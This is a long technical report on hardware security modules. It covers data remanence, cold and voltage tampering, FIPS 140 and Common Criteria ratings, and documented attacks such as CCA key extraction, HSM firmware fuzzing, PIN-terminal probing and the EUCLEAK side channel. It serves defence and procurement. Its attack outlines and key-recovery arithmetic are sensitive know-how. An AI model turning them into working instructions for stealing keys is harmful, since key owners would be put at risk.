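Suppose an attacker recovers a 128-bit key but 13 unknown bits are wrong. Ten thousand computers, each trying a billion keys per second, would test every possible correction in about six hours. With 25 wrong bits, the same machines would need about 800,000 years. Skorobogatov concluded that the memory should stay unpowered until at least 20% of its cells have lost their data. Longer keys leave more margin. A 256-bit key with a tenth of its bits wrong leaves about 2<sup>118</sup> candidates, far too many to try unless the module also stored error-correcting data that narrows the search.

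Newer chips still have this problem. Hoque and colleagues tested the SRAM inside a microcontroller by storing a picture in it. At room temperature, the picture began to degrade after about 14 milliseconds without power and was gone after 45. At −25 °C, it survived almost perfectly for 600 milliseconds.

Researchers disagree about whether chips retain data for longer as transistors shrink. *Tamper Resistance* reports that retention seems to have lengthened. Hoque and colleagues found the opposite in three chips from one manufacturer, where the oldest, with 250-nanometre features, held data longest and the 90-nanometre chip lost it soonest. Leakage probably explains both results, because a smaller transistor can leak more or less than its predecessor depending on its design. A module maker therefore cannot infer retention time from a chip's age or rely on an old test. Chip makers do not control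 retention time, and Anderson warns that the same make of chip might fail a test a year after passing it. Skorobogatov suggests measuring the standby current of every chip as a quick check on variation within a batch.

Dynamic RAM (DRAM), which the 4758 uses as working memory, stores each bit as charge that the chip has to refresh every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Most cells hold their charge much longer than that. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) cites an experiment in which a chip cooled to −50 °C kept 99.9% of its data for minutes without power.

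### Cold, radiation and voltage

Low temperatures can preserve data in SRAM even when its power connection is shorted to ground. The 4758 therefore has a temperature sensor, and erases its keys if the temperature drops below a preset level, before the memory is cold enough to retain them.

Many designers set modules to erase their keys below −20 °C, because tests in the 1980s had found that memory chips began to hold data longer without power at that temperature. Skorobogatov's results undermined this rule because some of his chips held data for dangerously long above −20 °C, although others had to be at −50 °C or below to keep 80% of their data for a minute.

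Extreme cold can also disable the sensors. Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Chypothermia*, cooled three programmable chips with liquid nitrogen while they were running. The clocks failed at about −100, −150 and −176 °C, and the built-in sensors stopped working properly, but the stored data survived. One chip kept reporting the last temperature measured before its clock stopped. Another gave impossible readings without triggering its alarm. The team also cooled a version of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, to −36 °C and suddenly dropped its voltage. It failed to erase its keys because the cold had slowed the sensor that should have detected the clock stopping.

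These were ordinary development boards rather than complete modules. To lower the voltage, the researchers had to alter the board's power supply, which a module's tamper mesh should prevent. An attacker can cool a module without opening it, because heat leaves through the intact case. Cooling is slow, so a temperature sensor that triggers early can erase the keys before the electronics fail. Khojasteh Dana and colleagues note that equipment built for the Arctic has to tolerate −40 °C, which rules out an early trigger. A module that stays in a data centre can use a much stricter limit. The team's countermeasure is a sensor that heats itself to stay within its working range as the chip around it cools.

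Ionising radiation, such as X-rays, can also make SRAM retain its contents, and it may disrupt the erasure circuit. The 4758 erases its keys when its sensor detects a significant dose.

Voltage is harder to judge, because it falls to zero every time someone switches the computer off. The 4758 therefore treats low supply voltage as normal, holding the processor in reset and switching the alarm circuit to battery power. It treats voltage above the upper limit as tampering. The module resets when its temperature exceeds the operating limit and erases its keys when the temperature exceeds the higher storage limit.

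### Keys that leave an imprint

A value that stays in the same memory cells for years can leave a trace that survives erasure. The bit stored in an SRAM cell determines which of its transistors conduct, and those transistors age faster. *Silicon Dating* (2020) explains that a cell that has long held a 1 becomes more likely to hold a 0 when it is next powered on, and vice versa.

Anderson describes a security module that had used the same master keys for some years. When the memory was powered up again, about 90% of the relevant bits took the values of the old key, which was enough to recover it. He reports that cells start up with the stored value, whereas *Silicon Dating* describes ageing that favours the opposite value. This difference matters little to an attacker, who can invert the bits.

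Heat speeds up the ageing. In *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs*, Hovanes, Zhong and Guin (2022) kept the same black-and-white image in six commercial memory chips at 85 °C, and could retrieve an imprint of it after as little as four hours. They had recorded how each chip started up when new, information a thief would usually lack. One chip gave only part of the image, and combining several chips improved it.

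The 4758's software counters imprinting by periodically inverting the stored data, so that each cell holds a 1 for about as long as a 0 and both sides of the cell age at a similar rate. It has to do this throughout the module's life, because erasing the key does not undo the ageing.

### When the module erases good keys

The circuit responds to cold in an aircraft hold as it would to a cold attack. Each 4758 generates its identity key at the factory and leaves with its sensors armed, because IBM feared that someone might modify a module in transit without leaving visible marks. From then on, the module has to stay within its temperature limits. The manual for the later 4769 (IBM, 2021) allows shipping down to −34 °C and storage down to +1 °C, but Anderson notes that aircraft holds can reach −40 °C.

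If any sensor in the 4769 fires, whether through tampering or by accident, the module erases its identity key and never works again. Removing the batteries has the same effect. According to the manual, the low-battery warning level is 2.75 volts, and the batteries are dead below 2.0 volts. Before replacing the batteries on the 4758, a technician has to connect a fresh one as a temporary supply.

Some manufacturers offer a milder response. Thales' *Tamper Events* explains that an abnormal temperature or voltage halts a Luna module but destroys its keys only if the owner has chosen that setting. A dead or missing battery always destroys them. After a recoverable alarm, a restart restores a layer of encryption that the alarm removed, but after full destruction the owner needs a backup, according to Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions*. The milder setting prevents many accidental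 losses, but whatever the module needs for recovery remains in it after the alarm, when an attacker may have the module.

Military designers sometimes avoid lingering data by destroying the chip. Anderson describes memory sealed in a steel can with a thermite charge sized to burn the chip without letting gas escape. A false alarm does at least as much harm in such a device as in one that only erases its data.

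### Why IBM did not revive erased modules

IBM wanted to save hardware whenever possible, so Smith and Weingart designed a way to bring an erased 4758 back into service. One component held a separate set of secrets that the tamper response did not erase. A trusted authority would use these secrets to check that the module was genuine before allowing it to start again.

These secrets survive an attack, so someone could take a module apart, read them, and build a fake that passes the check. Smith and Weingart expected that a well-funded attacker could reassemble a module convincingly, so inspection would not reliably expose the fake. They called the problem "basically unsolvable". Once an honest module has erased its protected secrets, an attacker can see and copy everything left in it.

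To limit the damage, revival destroyed any remaining secrets and left the module without a certified identity key. The certification authority then had to initialise the module again, and could state in the new certificate that it had been revived, so that anyone relying on the certificate could decide whether to trust the module. Even so, IBM's support team declined to offer the procedure.

### Replicas and shared failures

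An owner who cannot revive a module needs another copy of the key. Modules can pass keys to each other in encrypted form, for example with the wrapping commands in PKCS#11, a common programming interface for modules (Špaček, 2026, *de DNSSEC issue root cause*).

Suppose an owner keeps n replicas, and each has a yearly chance p of erasing itself by accident. If the accidents are independent and nobody replaces an erased module until the year ends, the chance of losing every copy is

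P(loss) = p<sup>n</sup>

Each replica is also another target. If an attacker has a yearly chance q of extracting the key from any one of them, again independently, the chance that at least one gives it up is

P(theft) = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

which is close to n × q when q is small.

Independence is a generous assumption. Let c be the yearly chance of an event that erases all the replicas together. The chance of loss becomes

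P(loss) = c + (1 − c) × p<sup>n</sup>

The table uses invented values of p = 2%, q = 0.1% and c = 0.1%.

| Replicas | Loss, independent accidents | Loss, with a shared cause | Theft from at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.14% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.10% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.00002% | 0.10% | 0.4% |

A second replica is clearly worthwhile on these figures. With the shared cause included, a third lowers the risk of loss by only 0.04 percentage points and raises the risk of theft by 0.1 points, though it would cut the risk of loss fifty-fold if accidents were independent. Adding more replicas cannot bring the chance of loss below c.

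If the owner of two replicas always restores an erased one within a week, separate accidents erase both only when the second fails during that week. This lowers the risk of losing both to separate accidents from 0.04% to about 0.0015% a year, but does not change the risk that a single event erases both.

Shared causes are easy to create by accident. Batteries fitted on the same day tend to run down together, and modules sent in one shipment pass through the same cold hold. Maintenance can also create a shared cause. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* warns that if someone disconnects certain nShield modules from mains power to change a fan tray, the new tray must be in place within an hour to avoid a tamper event. A technician who misreads that instruction could repeat the mistake on every module in the rack. Owners can lower c by using separate sites and shipments, staggering battery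 changes, and never servicing two replicas on the same visit.

The theft column probably understates the risk as well. An attacker needs only one replica and can choose the worst guarded, so one careless site may matter more than the average. Retired replicas also need care. If several held the same key in the same form for years, without the periodic inversion that IBM used, an attacker could combine their imprints, much as Hovanes, Zhong and Guin did with their chips.

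## What do the standards for security modules require, and what do their levels prove?

Most buyers rely on a certificate, because drilling into a module to test its mesh would destroy the module. An independent laboratory tests samples of the same model, and a government agency or an industry council reviews the results.

The best-known certificates follow a US government standard, Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the programme with a Canadian agency, and licensed laboratories do the testing. The current version, FIPS 140-3, is a short document that refers to two international standards, ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759 for the tests, and adds some refinements. According to *Tamper Resistance*, the US government approved it after consulting for about a decade on whether to adopt an international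 standard.

### The four levels

AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a primer for chip customers, summarises the physical requirements. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, and a dash means the summary gives no requirement of that kind.

| Level | Enclosure | Tamper evidence | Detection and response | Environmental failure | Fault injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating | – | – | – | – |
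| 2 | Hides the internal workings from view | Required | – | – | – |
| 3 | Strong or hard, with openings that resist probing | Seals with unique numbers or other individual marks | Sensors on removable covers and doors, and immediate zeroization of unprotected keys | Protective sensors or laboratory testing | – |
| 4 | As level 3 | As level 3 | Sensors covering the whole enclosure | Protective sensors | Protection required |

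An attacker can replace a broken seal with a new one of the same design. If the seals are numbered, an inspector who has a record of the original number will notice the change.

"Environmental failure" means that heat, cold or abnormal voltage pushes the module outside its specified operating range. At level 3, the manufacturer can either build in sensors that respond to these conditions or have a laboratory show that the conditions don't compromise security. Level 4 requires the sensors, as well as protection against fault injection, in which an attacker deliberately causes a computing error. Anderson notes that one laser shot during an RSA signature, a common type of digital signature, can let an attacker work out the private key.

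Laboratories tested the IBM 4770, a level 4 module, under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. According to its security policy (IBM, 2023), the module stops working but keeps its keys if the temperature falls below 0 °C or rises above 83 °C. Below about −38 °C or above about 90 °C, it erases the keys in less than a millisecond and never works again.

The laboratory also tested the hardness of the 4770's enclosure at −42 °C and 93 °C, because potting can turn brittle in the cold or soften in the heat. Given the sensors' stated tolerances, the module might not erase its keys until it reaches −41 °C or 92 °C, so the tests went one degree beyond the range in which it could still hold keys.

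A module's overall level is the lowest it achieves in any area the standard covers, including physical security, key management and self-tests. The 4770 reached level 4 in all nine areas that applied to it. Apple labels some of its key-storage hardware "SL2/PHY3", meaning level 2 overall but level 3 for physical security. A buyer who mainly fears theft should therefore check the physical security level as well as the overall one.

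### The gap between levels 3 and 4

A level 3 module has to detect someone opening a cover or door, but it doesn't have to detect someone cutting through a strong wall. According to Anderson, potting the core in epoxy gives enough protection for a medium-level evaluation, although a patient attacker can scrape the epoxy away. At level 4, the sensors have to cover every side, so an attacker who avoids the lid should still trigger the erasure.

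Anderson calls the gap between levels 3 and 4 "huge" and says that experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. He traces the gap to the first FIPS 140 standard, in 1994. IBM's engineers had proposed six levels of protection, and the standard adopted the first three as its levels 1 to 3 and the sixth as its level 4, leaving out the fourth and fifth.

Many of the better commercial modules from the 1990s to 2019 fell between levels 3 and 4. Engineers called them "level 3.5" or "3+", but no such certificate existed. They were meant to keep out clever outsiders, make an attack hard for knowledgeable insiders and make it expensive for funded organisations. A level 3 certificate could therefore cover a module with a sensor on its lid or one with sensors almost everywhere, and buyers had to read the technical documents to find out which.

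The difference matters most after a theft, when no guard can hear the thief cutting into the enclosure. The keys then stay safe only if the module erases them or the enclosure keeps the thief out.

### Scoring an attack

FIPS levels mainly describe which protections a module has. Common Criteria and the payment card industry's module standard (PCI HSM) also estimate how much effort an attacker would need to defeat those protections.

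Common Criteria is an international system for evaluating the security of IT products. Evaluators look for ways to attack a product, then score each attack on five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access to the product, and equipment. The score is a simple sum:

S = time + expertise + knowledge + access + equipment

The points come from a table in the evaluators' manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation*. The example below applies the 2017 edition's table to an invented attack on a module. An expert with specialised equipment and some confidential design documents takes two months to develop and carry out the attack, and needs access to the module for less than a month. The right-hand columns show the same attack after someone has published it.

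| Factor | First attack | Points | After publication | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to two months | 7 | Up to one week | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the design | Restricted | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Access | Less than a month | 4 | Less than a month | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 24 | | 12 |

The manual converts the total into a rating:

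| Score of the attack | Strongest attacker that the product resists |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | None |
| 10–13 | Basic |
| 14–19 | Enhanced-basic |
| 20–24 | Moderate |
| 25 or more | High |

If the first attack is the easiest that the evaluators can find, the module resists "moderate" attackers and misses the top rating by one point. Publishing the attack halves the score, and the module then resists only "basic" attackers, although the hardware has not changed. A score therefore reflects what attackers knew at the time of the evaluation, and an old score may be too high.

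The result also depends on where evaluators assume the module will be. An attack that needs access for a month or more scores 10 points for access instead of 4. The invented attack would then score 30, and the module would receive the top rating. Needing a month's access adds as many points as three months' work, so evaluators who assume that guards will keep attackers away can raise a product's rating considerably. The owner benefits from that rating only if the guards are really there.

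PCI HSM uses similar factors but scores an attack in two phases. The first, identification, covers working out the attack, which someone can do on modules bought for practice. The second, exploitation, covers carrying it out on the target. The standard sets a minimum score for the two phases together and another for exploitation alone. Without the second minimum, a module could pass because an attack took a year to devise, even if repeating it took only ten minutes. For a root key, the exploitation score is more informative, because a thief may have plenty of time to prepare but only minutes alone with the real module. Some PCI approvals apply only to modules kept in a controlled environment, so a buyer has to check for that condition.

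Under either scheme, a high score means that the evaluators found no cheaper attack. They may have missed one.

### What changed on 21 September 2026

Federal agencies could install FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems until 21 September 2026, a date NIST had announced years in advance. After that, the modules' certificates would move to a historical list.

According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, US federal agencies should not use a module from the historical list in a new system, but they can still buy one for an existing system. They can also keep using modules they already have, after assessing the risk. A historical certificate is different from a revoked one, which nobody may cite as proof of compliance. The restriction on historical modules doesn't apply to private AI developers, who can install them unless a customer or contract requires a current certificate.

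The change affected the established level 4 modules. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) is a level 4 certificate for the 4770 running EP11, one of IBM's two software packages for it. Its final date was 21 September 2026. The older 4767, another level 4 module, was also on the historical list, according to NIST's *Certificate #3164* (2018).

IBM has applied to have the 4770 certified under FIPS 140-3. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed two submissions under review, one for EP11 and one for CCA, IBM's banking software. NIST had not certified the 4770 under the new standard in the two years before that date.

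The module most likely to hold a FIPS 140-3 level 4 certificate is the ENFORCER R2, from Private Machines, which NIST certified on 9 November 2026 (certificate 5569). Its predecessor, the R1, had a level 4 enclosure that erased its secrets when someone tampered with it, according to NIST's *Certificate #3932*. NIST's list of certified modules doesn't include their levels, and a new model may receive a different level from the old one, so a buyer would need to check the R2's own certificate to confirm its level.

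Being on the list proves little about a module's physical protection. The 771 certificates active at the end of November included one for Nvidia's H100, an AI processor, and many for software libraries, which have no enclosure.

Another level 4 candidate, Utimaco's CSe-Series, is still being validated, according to the company's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*. The testing laboratory has had reviewers' questions to resolve since 10 November.

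Buyers who accept level 3 already have current options. Thales TCT (2026) announced in July that its Luna T-Series had reached level 3 under FIPS 140-3. The certificate covers several post-quantum algorithms, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

A private developer may therefore have to choose between a current level 3 certificate and a historical level 4 one. If the main fear is that someone will steal the module and dismantle it, the level 4 certificate is better evidence, because becoming historical on 21 September didn't change the enclosure it covers. The level 3 module may have more modern cryptography. In the 4770's certified mode, for example, the owner must switch off a setting for post-quantum algorithms.

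Certification is slow. The R2 was already waiting for review on 7 September 2025, according to *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025) by sec-certs, a project that tracks security certificates. It received its certificate 14 months later. At the end of November 2026, 181 submissions were in progress, and one storage drive had been waiting for review since August 2025.

### Parts beyond the boundary

A certificate covers what is inside the security boundary. The 4770 is a card that plugs into a server. The server is outside the boundary, as are any data keys the module has released to it.

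Manufacturers can also exclude some components from the requirements if they show that those components don't affect security. The R1's certificate, reproduced in sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*, refers to "excluded components" but leaves the list to a separate security policy. The certificate also applied only when the owner used a trusted path (a protected channel for communicating with the module) as the policy specified.

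A product can contain a certified module without being certified itself. NIST advises buyers to ask the vendor for a signed letter stating that the module provides all the product's cryptographic services, and to check the certificate number and version against NIST's records. The vendor writes the product description that appears with each certificate, and NIST doesn't verify it.

The programme doesn't assess a module's supply chain either. NIST leaves buyers to judge a supplier's reliability, reputation and ownership. A buyer worried about design tampering before manufacture or swapped modules during delivery has to investigate those risks separately. Certification also doesn't predict how long a module will last. The certificates state that nobody has tested the products for reliability and that the agencies give no warranty (NIST, 2025).

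### Firmware that has changed since testing

NIST certifies specific versions of hardware and firmware, so a product complies only while it runs a certified version. IBM's policy for the 4770 identifies each layer of firmware by a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if the code does. Any other firmware is outside the validation, even if IBM wrote and signed it.

Certification applies to specific combinations of hardware and firmware. The 4770's certificate pairs one set of firmware with six hardware part numbers and a later set with four others. If an owner installs the later firmware on one of the first six, the combination is uncertified, even though both components are certified.

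When someone finds a flaw, the owner must therefore either install the fix and lose the certificate's assurance, perhaps for a year or more, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. A developer that has to show an auditor a valid certificate may be tempted to delay an urgent fix. Where no rule requires the certificate, installing the fix is usually the better choice, because attackers can exploit a flaw they know about even in a certified module.

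Manufacturers reduce the problem by continually submitting new versions. Entrust's nShield 5s received a FIPS 140-3 certificate on 15 June 2026, and another submission for the same module was under review by 30 July. At the end of November, Amazon had three submissions in progress for the module behind its cloud key service. By contrast, the 4770's certificate, first issued in August 2023, was updated only once, in March 2025.

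A card's certification also applies only while the card has the right settings. The 4770 has a certified mode and an uncertified one, and switching between them erases its secrets so that no key carries over. The certified mode requires the owner to disable more than a dozen settings besides the post-quantum one, some of which allow short keys or older algorithms.

### The application on the module

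A module can have a secure enclosure and still run a program that gives away its keys. Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond found this problem in CCA, the program that most owners of IBM's 4758 used. The 4758 had a level 4 certificate and a formally verified operating system, which means the operating system had been mathematically proved to meet its specification. Even so, a programmer with access to the host computer could make the module leak keys or PINs by sending it a series of permitted commands.

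Certificates differ in how much of this software they cover. The 4767's certificate lists a single firmware version, in the format IBM uses for its start-up layer, so the validation appears to have left out the operating system and the application. The 4770's certificate includes both. Both certificates show level 4, so a buyer comparing them could easily miss the difference.

But including an application in a certificate doesn't mean that its commands are safe in every combination. Testers check, among other things, that the approved algorithms give correct answers and that users must authenticate themselves. The kind of flaw that Anderson and Bond found can arise even when every command works as specified. An AI developer who writes a custom program to release weight-encryption keys would have to look for such flaws independently.

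### Is a certificate worth having?

Anderson reports several criticisms of the older FIPS 140 standards. They did not cover some side channels, or attacks through a module's commands or through buffer overflows, in which excess input overwrites memory. They were written on the assumption that a module's users were people in a company rather than other parts of a computer system, and they were aimed largely at outdated technology. They also allowed a random number generator that contained a secret weakness attributed to the US National Security Agency. Critics also complained that NIST kept changing the rules through guidance notes instead of updating the standard regularly.

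Some of these complaints are now weaker. NIST has withdrawn the flawed generator, and ISO/IEC 19790 has a section on non-invasive attacks, which include side channels. The objection about commands still stands, because a badly designed interface can leak keys even if the algorithms are correct and the enclosure is strong.

Anderson also writes that many banks buy expensive secure modules to satisfy formal requirements, then rely on other access controls to keep attackers away from them. Some firms sell firewalls to protect the modules from malicious commands.

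The case for certification is that most buyers lack the tools and expertise to test modules themselves, and manufacturers have an interest in overstating their products' strength. Published security policies also give buyers precise facts that advertisements seldom include, such as the temperature at which a module erases its keys. A demanding standard can improve designs too, as it did when IBM had to replace its older membranes to get the 4758 to level 4.

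The best evidence for level 4 comes from Anderson. He and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way to defeat its hardware. The weaknesses they found were in the commands it accepted. Their failure to defeat the hardware is meaningful evidence because they had the skill and the motive to break a high-profile product, but it doesn't prove that a module is unbreakable, and it isn't evidence about level 3. Anderson also writes that the best modules in banking and government withstand every known type of physical attack.

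## How have security modules been attacked?

Anderson's group never got through the enclosure of the IBM 4758, but one of its members, Mike Bond, helped extract keys from a working 4758 using commands it accepted. Other attackers have exploited firmware, casings, the signals chips give off, and the people who handle the equipment.

### Commands that give away keys

In 2001, Bond and Richard Clayton attacked a 4758 running CCA, IBM's banking software, in a simulated bank. CCA held keys for DES, a cipher with 56-bit keys, and for 3DES, a stronger version that applies DES three times. One of these keys lets its holder calculate any customer's PIN from the account number on the card. IBM designed CCA so that no employee could extract such a key alone. According to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, one corrupt employee could do it with a single permission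 and about 20 minutes alone with the module.

The attack exploited how banks loaded split keys. Three officers each typed in one part, and the module combined them. No officer could work out the final key alone, but any officer could change it in a predictable way by changing their own part. One person could make thousands of related keys this way, and discovering any one of them would reveal the rest. Another flaw let that person turn keys no stronger than plain DES into one that CCA accepted as full strength and would use to export the valuable keys.

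Having many related keys made it practical to find one by trial. If a machine tests r keys per second and any of m keys will do, the average time to find one is

T = 2<sup>56</sup> / (r × m)

Bond and Clayton used a $995 circuit board that tested 33 million keys per second. Trying every key against one target would have taken about 69 years, but searching against 16,384 targets at once took 37 hours on average to find one of them. The attack required two such searches, and the actual runs took between 5 and 37 hours each.

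In *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, Bond and Clayton explain that an earlier version of their attack needed three visits to the module, with a week to a month of computing between them. Because banks usually complete a first audit within three days, they redesigned the attack to collect everything in one ten-minute session, so that an insider could finish before an audit exposed it. They add that an insider would choose the module over the bank's main computer because copying a key changes nothing, while changing an account balance leaves records that are hard to clean up.

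IBM fixed the flaws in February 2002 with a new version of CCA, in which the officer who checks a key can no longer alter it. Owners who wanted the new version for other reasons could switch the fixes off. Bond and Clayton had found the same weakness in a second command only because they built the attack instead of describing it on paper. They recommended fixing the general weakness, since patching one command at a time is likely to miss other vulnerable commands.

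*Tamper Resistance* gives two reasons why such flaws kept appearing. CCA had to support commands from older devices, and Visa occasionally required new commands for new payment features. These new commands could introduce the same flaw into every bank's modules at once. An AI developer has an advantage because a module that only unwraps weight keys and signs firmware needs few commands, and the developer can disable or leave out the rest.

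Attackers can still exploit a security module through its commands. In 2026, CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, described two vulnerabilities in the reference code for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that many computers use to prove what software they are running. An attacker with privileged access to the chip's commands may be able to obtain credentials for fake keys and forge attestations. Manufacturers build products from reference code, so one mistake in the code can affect many products.

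### Firmware that trusts the wrong party

The Luna CA3, made by Chrysalis-ITS, was a removable card that stored private keys for organisations that issue digital certificates. It had a FIPS level 3 certificate. In *Unwrapping the Chrysalis*, Bond, Cvrček and Murdoch (2004) describe taking apart a card that had stopped working. The card had no potting, and they copied its firmware in less than a day. The project took seven months, mostly because they had to work out what the code did from about 1,700 pages of machine instructions. AI models can now do much of this reading, so the same work would probably take less time today.

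The Luna card could copy its keys to another Luna card as a backup. It first checked that the other card had a certificate signed by Chrysalis. The researchers found an undocumented command that loaded a different key for checking certificates. They used it to make a working card accept a certificate they had signed themselves. Their software then posed as a second card, received the private keys and decrypted them.

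Loading the substituted key required the authority of the card's security officer, although Anderson's summary calls the key "unauthenticated". Decrypting the copied keys also required a secret that the owner kept on a separate physical token. The danger came from the officer, who had permission to make backups but was not supposed to see the keys. An outsider who stole only the card could not have used this attack. Bond and colleagues report no repair and present their work partly as a way for owners to move keys to another manufacturer's device.

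In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune attacked a hardware security module without needing any permission from its owner. They worked for Ledger, which makes hardware for storing cryptocurrency keys. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) describes the attack without naming the product. CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019) identifies the module as a SafeNet ProtectServer with a FIPS level 3 certificate.

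Campana and Bédrune assumed that an attacker had taken over the server containing the module but had no password for the module. They sent the module many randomly altered commands, a method called fuzzing, and found 14 memory-handling errors. One error let them run their own code inside the module without logging in. The module encrypted its stored secrets with an internal key, but that code could fetch the key, so they could extract all the secrets. They could also make the random number generator predictable, which would expose keys the owner created later.

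A separate flaw made it possible to install firmware without the manufacturer's signature, including a backdoor that survived later updates. The manufacturer fixed all the vulnerabilities, but the fix would not remove a backdoor that was already installed. An owner who suspected an earlier break-in would have to replace both the module and its keys.

According to Ledger, nobody had found these errors sooner because modules are expensive and sit in secure rooms, so independent researchers seldom test them. The ProtectServer ran a version of Linux from 2009. Its main program had full control of the system, so a single error in it was enough to expose every key.

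### Gaps in the enclosure

Like security modules, the PIN terminals used in shops contain keys and tamper sensors, but they cost far less. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two certified models widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each. One way to meet Visa's requirements was to show that installing a device to steal PINs would cost over $25,000 per terminal. They did this with a bent paperclip in one model and a needle in the other, without setting off the sensors. With practice, the attack took minutes. In February 2008, they repeated the Ingenico attack for BBC television on a terminal from a London shop.

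Most of the sensors worked as intended, and both terminals protected their stored keys fairly well. But the bank card and the terminal exchanged the PIN and card details unencrypted, over a wire that the sensors did not adequately cover, and those details were enough to copy the card's magnetic strip. An industry insider told the researchers that the parts of a similar product met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody had explained to the designers how they fitted together. An AI developer could make the same mistake by keeping the root key in an excellent module but sending data keys to servers over an unprotected connection.

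Drimer and colleagues wanted banks to issue cards that could receive an encrypted PIN and to stop storing a full copy of the magnetic strip on the chip, because they did not think patching the terminals would solve the problem. Encryption alone could also fail, since terminals read from the card whether it accepts encrypted PINs. On 8 of the 15 cards the team examined, an attacker could alter that information and make the terminal send the PIN unencrypted. The researchers also sent questions to the industry, but Ingenico did not reply, according to the University of Cambridge.

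Skorobogatov (2018), in *Is Hardware Security prepared for unexpected discoveries?*, removed the protective epoxy from a chip while it was running, which had long been thought impossible. The chip was in a Digipass 270, a small device that generates login codes. The Digipass keeps its signing key in battery-powered memory and loses it if the power is interrupted for more than a few seconds. He exposed the chip without cutting the power, and the device still worked afterwards.

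This experiment shows that a battery-powered memory is not safe just because it loses its contents when the power fails. It does not show that attackers can defeat sensing wires embedded in epoxy, although Anderson cites it as evidence of this. The only wires Skorobogatov describes under the epoxy are the ordinary ones that connect the chip to its circuit board, and he says the Digipass is less well protected than devices with tamper-resistant enclosures. He did not read the key, but he explains that an attacker could go on to probe the memory with more advanced equipment.

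A more recent case involved Entrust's nShield appliances, which are full-size network computers with a security module on a card inside. In 2025, testers found several ways to attack the outer computer. An attacker could open the case without leaving evidence, because the tamper label could come off undamaged, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59703 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The attacker could then access a debugging connector (GCVE's *GHSA-j3px-xpp5-mpfc*, 2025), make a lasting change to the firmware of the board that manages the case (GCVE's *CVE-2025-59694*), and falsify tamper events (NVD's *CVE-2025-59702*). An owner who checked both the label and the tamper log might therefore find nothing wrong.

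Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) states that the testers did not reach the module inside the appliance or its keys. The company released a software update and had received no reports of anyone using the attack against customers. These are the manufacturer's claims, but they fit the published entries, which concern the appliance around the module. Software can block a port or correct a log but can't make a label harder to remove, so owners still have to control who gets near the appliance.

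### Signals and disturbances

Side channels, such as timing or radio emissions, can leak a chip's key even when its enclosure and commands work as intended. The 4758 has a metal shield and a power supply filter to block such signals. Smaller security chips have less room for shielding and depend more on careful programming.

Security chips made by Infineon had a programming flaw of this kind. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, showed how to extract their private keys for ECDSA, a common type of digital signature. For each signature, the chip picks a secret random number k, which it must never reveal. It then computes

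s = k<sup>−1</sup> × (h + r × d) mod n

where d is the private key, h is a digest of the message, r is a number derived from k, and n is a fixed public constant. The signature consists of r and s, and a checker can compute h from the message. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate the private key:

d = (s × k − h) × r<sup>−1</sup> mod n

The time Infineon's software took to compute k<sup>−1</sup> depended on k, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed it. Infineon had tried to hide k by multiplying it by a random 32-bit number, but Roche explains in later slides that the leaked timing was enough to work out the product. A 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can try them all to recover k.

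The attack affected the YubiKey 5, a login device, and the YubiHSM 2, a small security module, according to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024). The advisory does not list YubiKey firmware from 5.7.0 or YubiHSM firmware from 2.4.0 as affected. NinjaLab, Roche's company, notes that an attacker needs physical access, expensive equipment, custom software and technical skill. It had not tested the attack on other products that use the chips. Someone with the extracted key could clone the login device, as Kondziela notes in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025).

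How much an owner can do about a leaking chip depends on how quickly it leaks. *SoK*, a survey of circuit board attacks by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, distinguishes leaks that reveal a key after a few operations from leaks that require many thousands. Programmers have to eliminate the fast leaks. Owners can make the slow ones less useful by replacing keys often or limiting how many operations a long-lived key performs. A root key is hard to replace but seldom needs to perform many operations, so strictly limiting its use causes little inconvenience.

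Attackers can also send signals into a chip. Anderson and Markus Kuhn (1996) explained in *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* that a very short disturbance to a chip's power or clock can make it execute the wrong instruction. A chip that misses the instruction to stop sending a reply may go on to send the rest of its memory, including keys. One family of smartcard chips had a sensor for abnormally slow clocks, which would have made some tampering harder, but normal fluctuations at start-up caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using it. Harrison and colleagues suggest that designers repeat critical checks at random intervals, so that one well-timed disturbance is not enough.

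### Visits, repairs and deliveries

Early bank modules read their master keys from memory chips that staff plugged in at start-up. An employee could take a chip home and copy it. Some banks kept keys on paper instead, and Anderson found cases where a cash machine's master keys were kept in a branch's correspondence file, where any employee could look them up.

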